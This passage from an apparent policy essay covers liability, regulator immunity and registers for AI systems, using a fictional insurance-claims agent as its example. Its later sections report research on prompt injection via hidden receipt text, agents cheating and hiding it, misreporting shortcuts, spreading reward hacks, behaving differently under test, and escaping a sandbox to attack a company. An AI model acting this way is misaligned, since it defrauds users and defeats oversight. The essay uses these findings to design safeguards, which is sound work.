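It is less clear whom the patient should sue, because each renewal carries a physician's name even if no physician has checked it. The state's promise not to discipline those physicians binds the licensing authority and would not stop a patient from suing. A physician who had never seen the case could argue that they owed the patient no duty of care, while Doctronic could argue that the physician named on the prescription was responsible. Utah could avoid this dispute by requiring the company to accept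 liability in writing for every renewal that no physician checked in advance.

### Should approval protect the maker?

The majority in *Riegel* gave one of the best arguments for protecting companies from liability. The FDA has to weigh a device's harms and benefits, but a jury sees the injured patient and not the people the device has helped, so it may punish a company for a risk that was worth taking. Separate juries could also hold the same product to conflicting standards, which is a particular problem for software that runs identically everywhere.

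*The history of state preemption and medical device regulation* (Thomason, Bucshon and colleagues, 2026) warns that differing state rules on medical AI could bring back the inconsistent regulation that existed before 1976 and raised the cost of compliance. That concern is mainly about state regulation, however, and Congress could override state rules while leaving patients free to sue. American vehicle law similarly bars states from setting standards that differ from the federal ones on the same aspect of a vehicle's performance, but generally lets people sue a maker that meets the federal standards.

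Protecting makers from lawsuits is hard to justify when the regulator has examined little evidence. Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, argues that the FDA is shifting its checks from before sale to after sale, and that 510(k) clearance is a poor fit for AI because a model's behaviour comes from statistical patterns in its training data. Similar concerns apply to the FDA's breakthrough programme, which speeds up the development and review of some devices for serious conditions. *Breakthrough or Breakaway Innovation* (2026) proposes reducing makers' protection from lawsuits over these devices and having the FDA supervise the devices more closely.

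Lawsuits can also uncover information that a regulator never received, because courts can order companies to hand over internal documents. If approval had blocked lawsuits over Cruise's 2023 crash, the company would have had even more reason to withhold video of it.

From 1996, Michigan law largely prevented people from suing over drugs that the FDA had approved, unless the company had misled or bribed the agency. Michigan residents often could not bring claims that people in other states could. The state repealed the law with effect from 2024.

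The European approach is better for registers. Approval should count as evidence that a system was reasonably safe, and breaking a condition of the register entry should count heavily against the company. A court could give the approval more weight if the regulator had tested the exact feature and software version involved, and no weight if the company had withheld relevant results.

If a government wants to shield makers from all liability, it should compensate victims some other way. The United States did this for childhood vaccines in 1986. Injured people claim first from a fund and face tight restrictions on suing manufacturers. A tax on each dose, set at 75 cents per disease covered, finances the fund. A register could charge a similar fee per mile or per patient.

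### Suing the regulator

Victims may also want to sue the officials who approved the system, but they will rarely succeed. In Britain, much depends on whether the victim was injured or only lost money. In *Reeman v Department of Transport* (1997), the Court of Appeal rejected a claim for financial loss by people who had bought a fishing boat with an official safety certificate that the department should not have issued. A year later, in *Perrett v Collins*, the same court let a passenger injured in a light aircraft sue the inspector who had certified it as fit to fly.

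By this reasoning, a pedestrian hit by an authorised car would have a better claim than an owner whose car lost value when the minister withdrew its authorisation. But the inspector in *Perrett* had checked that particular aircraft. A minister who authorises a whole type of car, mostly on the maker's evidence, is much less directly connected to any one crash.

American law protects the federal government from claims over officials' judgement, but not over their failure to follow clear rules. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court blocked claims over a fatal fire on a Boeing 707 because the FAA was entitled to decide how thoroughly to check each design. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), it allowed the family of a child who caught polio from a vaccine to argue that officials had licensed the vaccine without test data the rules required. A state government may have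 wider immunity. Utah's law, for example, generally protects the state from claims over its decision to grant or refuse an approval.

These rulings give governments a reason to keep a register's requirements vague, since officials cannot breach duties they don't have. Legislators should write specific requirements anyway. If the law requires the regulator to see crash data or repeat a sample of the tests before it lists a system, the state should be liable to people injured because officials skipped that step.

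Private assessors are more exposed to liability. In 2021 a French appeal court upheld a finding that TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, had been negligent in its checks on PIP, a breast implant maker that had secretly used cheap industrial silicone. A regulator that relies on outside assessors should therefore require them to carry enough insurance to cover the harm a bad assessment could cause.

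## Assessing a general-purpose AI agent for listing

A general-purpose AI agent can do many jobs, unlike cars, eye-screening software and prescription services, which each do one. It uses a general model to plan its own steps and has tools for running software, sending messages and spending money. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's technology regulator, describes an agent by its "action-space", which is everything its tools and permissions let it do, and its autonomy, which is how far it decides for itself how to reach a goal. Agents that operate a computer and browser have a very large action-space, since they can do anything a person could do with the same equipment.

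No regulator can test all of that, so a company that wanted its agent listed would have to narrow it first.

### An agent that settles small claims

Suppose an insurer applies to list SettleSmall, a fictional agent that pays claims for broken phones and tablets before staff review them. It handles 1,000 claims a day and pays £150 on average.

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Task | Decides and pays claims for accidental damage to phones and tablets under one home insurance policy |
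| Model | One fixed version of a general model, named in the entry |
| May read | The customer's policy and past claims, and the form, photographs and receipts for the current claim |
| May do | Ask the customer up to three questions through the insurer's website, approve the claim, and pay the bank account already on file |
| May not do | Refuse or reduce a claim, browse the web, contact anyone else, change bank details, or open another customer's file |
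| Spending limit | £300 per claim, one payment per customer per year, and £200,000 a day in total |
| Exclusions | Theft, injury, business equipment, suspected fraud, and any customer who asks for a person |
| Human involvement | Nobody checks a claim before payment. Staff decide every claim the agent refers, and audit 200 random payments a week |

The insurer should enforce these limits outside the model, by having the payment system reject any request above £300. If the only safeguard is an instruction never to pay more than that, the model may misread it or a fraudster may find wording that gets round it. The payment system should also enforce the daily cap, so that the agent can lose no more than £200,000 in a day even if it pays every claim wrongly.

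SettleSmall can approve claims but not refuse them, so most of its mistakes cost the insurer money. The insurer can afford these mistakes and has good reason to look for them, whereas a customer whose claim was wrongly refused might give up. Customers could still suffer if the agent referred some groups' claims to the slower staff queue more often than others', so the insurer should report referral rates by group.

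### How the evidence differs from that for a car or an eye scan

In the IDx-DR trial, specialists with better images could establish whether a patient had the disease. Insurance claims are harder to verify, because a photograph can't show whether a customer dropped a phone or threw it, and experienced claims handlers disagree about what a policy covers. The best available standard is probably to have two handlers decide each test claim separately, without seeing the agent's answer, and a third settle any disagreement. Testing against the insurer's old decisions would be cheaper but would reward the agent for repeating old mistakes.

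Unlike pedestrians around a self-driving car, some claimants will study a claims agent for weaknesses to exploit. They can edit a photograph, or hide text in a receipt instructing the agent to approve the claim (prompt injection). *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security company Gray Swan's public record of AI safety tests, includes a November 2026 contest in which people attacked 24 models. The attacks succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against the most resistant model and 11.4% against the least. At 0.3%, someone who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. People also share tricks that work. Confidence bounds assume a steady failure rate, but the rate can rise when fraudsters discover a weakness, so a clean record over 100,000 claims is weak evidence of how the agent will perform in the week after that.

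In other ways the evidence is easier to get. SettleSmall would handle 3,000 claims in three days. If staff checked them all and found no serious error, the upper bound on the serious error rate would be 0.1%. A driverless fleet needs years to produce comparable evidence about deaths. A wrong payment also loses only a small amount of money, which the insurer can sometimes recover.

Testers have to examine what the agent did as well as what it decided. It might pay the right amount after opening another customer's file, and a test that scored only the payment would count this as a success.

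### Getting the same task right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 sets of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 86% of sets when a set counted only if the model was right on all 16 tries, four at each variant.

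That 86% is a share of sets, so it does not mean an agent would mishandle 14% of claims. If errors were random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get all 16 tries right in only 61% of sets. The best models did better because their errors clustered on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on every try. An insurer could find these failures by testing each type of claim once, and send the types the agent gets wrong to staff. The rest came from questions a model got right on some tries and wrong on others, which a single test run could easily miss. Anyone testing SettleSmall should therefore run each test claim several times and vary details that should not matter, such as the customer's name.

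Misreading images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which is a bad sign for an agent that has to judge cracked screens and read crumpled receipts. More reasoning time helps little with interpreting images. When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning setting of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its consistency score rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones.

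These results make two obvious safeguards look weaker. The insurer could have a second model check the first, but different models often failed on the same question, and in one set 15 of the 18 failed the same variant. The insurer could also tell the agent to refer any claim it was unsure about, but Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in only 39% of the cases they got wrong, and OpenAI's in 7%. Nobody measured how often the models did so when they were right.

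The researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so these error rates are not estimates for everyday work. They also asked for a single answer and allowed no tools, whereas an agent works through several steps. If a claim took ten steps and the agent got each one right 98% of the time, about 18% of claims would contain a mistake, unless the agent noticed and corrected it.

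People working alone without tools also made mistakes, answering 91% of the original questions in these sets correctly even though the researchers had dropped any that fewer than three in four people could solve. The fair comparison for SettleSmall is with the insurer's own staff working on the same files.

### Cheating

An agent can also complete a task in a way its users would never accept. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports how often 20 models cheated when Gray Swan put them through 25 scenarios. The rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report this. SettleSmall might cheat by recording that it had checked a photograph it never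 opened, or by paying doubtful claims because the insurer judges it on how many claims it closes.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs. At that rate, an agent handling 1,000 claims a day would cheat on 41 of them. The confidence interval is 1.2% to 7.8%, which corresponds to 12 to 78 claims a day.

These numbers don't predict how often an agent will cheat in real work. Researchers design such scenarios to see whether an agent will cheat, so each one presumably gives it an opportunity, while most claims for a cracked phone may not. If one claim in 50 gave it an opportunity, a rate of 4.1% would mean less than one case a day. The true figure could also be higher, because real work may contain opportunities that the researchers did not think of.

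How often an agent cheats also depends on the agents around it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". If SettleSmall ran as 50 copies that shared notes on past claims, the insurer would have to test the copies together. If it found a bad shortcut, it would also have to delete the shortcut from the notes rather than just label it "rejected".

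Reports from ordinary use cannot yet show how often AI agents fail. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 incidents that users described in public posts and classes 121 of them as severe. The reports are unverified, and nobody knows how many tasks the same agents completed without trouble.

### Why passing a test may not be enough

Agents sometimes cheat on tests. NIST, the American government's standards agency, found cases in which agents solved test tasks using information they would not have had in real use. If an insurer tested SettleSmall on old claims and left the final decisions in the claims database, the agent could look them up and score 100%.

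Asking the agent afterwards would not settle the matter. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models in a set of British security tests took banned shortcuts, and that when asked, they said this was wrong less than half the time. UK AISI, the government institute that ran the tests, used software to review the complete record of each agent's reasoning and actions. It treats its counts as minimums because the software may miss cases. A regulator would need similar access to SettleSmall's logs.

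Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Approval based on testing assumes that a system will behave the same way in use, and more tests of the same kind cannot check that assumption. For years, Volkswagen sold cars with software that detected emissions tests and lowered emissions during them. A regulator could make tests harder to recognise by putting test claims into the live queue and auditing real payments without warning. The regulator should still rely mainly on limits that hold however the model behaves.

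The insurer's payment limits need testing too. In July 2026, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test escaped from an environment that was supposed to be offline and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were working on hacking tasks, so the case is very different from a claims agent with three permitted actions. But the insurer should still pay security testers to attack the limits with an agent that tries to break them.

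### Approving the model, the product or the deployment

A regulator could approve the general model, the finished claims software, or the software as one insurer uses it.

| What the regulator approves | What the approval would cover | Main problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model | Every product that uses it, from claims handling to ordering medicines | The harm it can do depends on tools and permissions that other companies choose |
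| The finished product | The claims software at any insurer that buys it | Insurers have different policies, payment systems and spending limits |
| The deployment | The software at one insurer, with the permissions in its entry | Every insurer needs its own entry |

Approving the model would take the fewest decisions, but customers would learn very little from the approval. IMDA bases its risk assessment on the actions an agent can take, whether anyone can reverse them, and how much the agent decides for itself. A model's supplier controls few of these factors. The AI model registries that McKernon and colleagues propose could still help, because they would record test results that every later application could use.

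Registers should list each deployment, for the same reason that drone authorities name the operator and the conditions of the flight. This need not create excessive repeated work. If 30 insurers bought the same software, the regulator could examine the shared evidence once. Each insurer would then show that its own payment limits work and that the agent applies that insurer's policy correctly.

### Official frameworks and proposals

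Singapore launched its framework for agents in January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as guidance for organisations, so it involves no official approval or public list. Under the framework, organisations should assess the risks before they deploy an agent, restrict its tools and permissions, and make clear who is responsible for what. They should also test whether the agent completes tasks accurately, follows policy and uses its tools properly, then release it gradually and keep monitoring it.

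IMDA wants people to approve high-stakes or irreversible actions, but accepts that continuous oversight of every task is impractical at scale. At the loosest of its four levels of human involvement, the agent finishes its work without approval and people may audit it afterwards. SettleSmall would operate at that level. Where people approve actions, a reviewer who approves everything in two seconds is probably not reading the requests. The May 2026 edition suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule the agent and how long they take to respond.

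Other work focuses on identifying agents. According to Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* (2026), the first edition of Singapore's framework recommended giving each agent a unique identity tied to a supervising agent, a user or a department. In its concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST asked what information such an identity needs to contain. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* explains that NIST's project would let investigators trace an action to the agent that took it and to the person who gave the agent permission. The project would adapt existing login and access standards for this. Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026) reports that the concept paper drew more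 than 600 formal responses.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Alan Chan and colleagues, discusses certification, in which someone vouches for particular claims about an agent. A certificate's value depends on the claim. An assessor can confirm that a payment system blocks payments above £300, but nobody could honestly certify that an agent will never be fooled.

An agent's identity shows who is acting and on whose behalf, but not whether the agent is safe to run without monitoring. It would still make a register more useful. If SettleSmall included its register entry number with every payment, a bank could check that the entry was active before releasing the money.

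### What a regulator could list now

A regulator could reasonably list SettleSmall today if it passed a staged trial. Staff might check the first 3,000 claims before payment and the next 10,000 soon after payment. The limit per claim could start at £50 and rise to £300 only if the error rate stayed below that of the insurer's own handlers. Public listing would matter less than it does for cars, whose status police need to know at the roadside. But customers may want to know that no person has read their claim, and an insurance regulator would want to know which companies rely on the same model.

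Sceptics can fairly reply that this proves little about general-purpose agents, because the insurer has removed nearly everything that made the agent general. A company might instead ask to list an agent that "helps run an office", with access to email, a browser and a company card. The regulator could not write test cases that represented this work, or give the right answer for most of them. The tests described here cover 136 sets of simple questions and 25 scenarios. They are good at exposing unreliable models, but no current test can show that an agent with such broad powers is safe to run unmonitored. A very low score for cheating would not change this, since an honest agent can still misread an invoice or obey an instruction hidden in an email.

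Refusing to list the office agent would not stop anyone from using it unless the law required approval for the actions it takes. Legislators would have to decide which actions need approval, such as moving other people's money or signing contracts on their behalf.

A company could try to assemble a general agent from narrow register entries, such as one for paying invoices and another for answering customers' emails. Each might pass its own tests. But an agent that does both can receive a stranger's email and then send money, so fraudsters could exploit it in a way they couldn't exploit either agent separately. The regulator would have to treat the combination as a new system and test it again.
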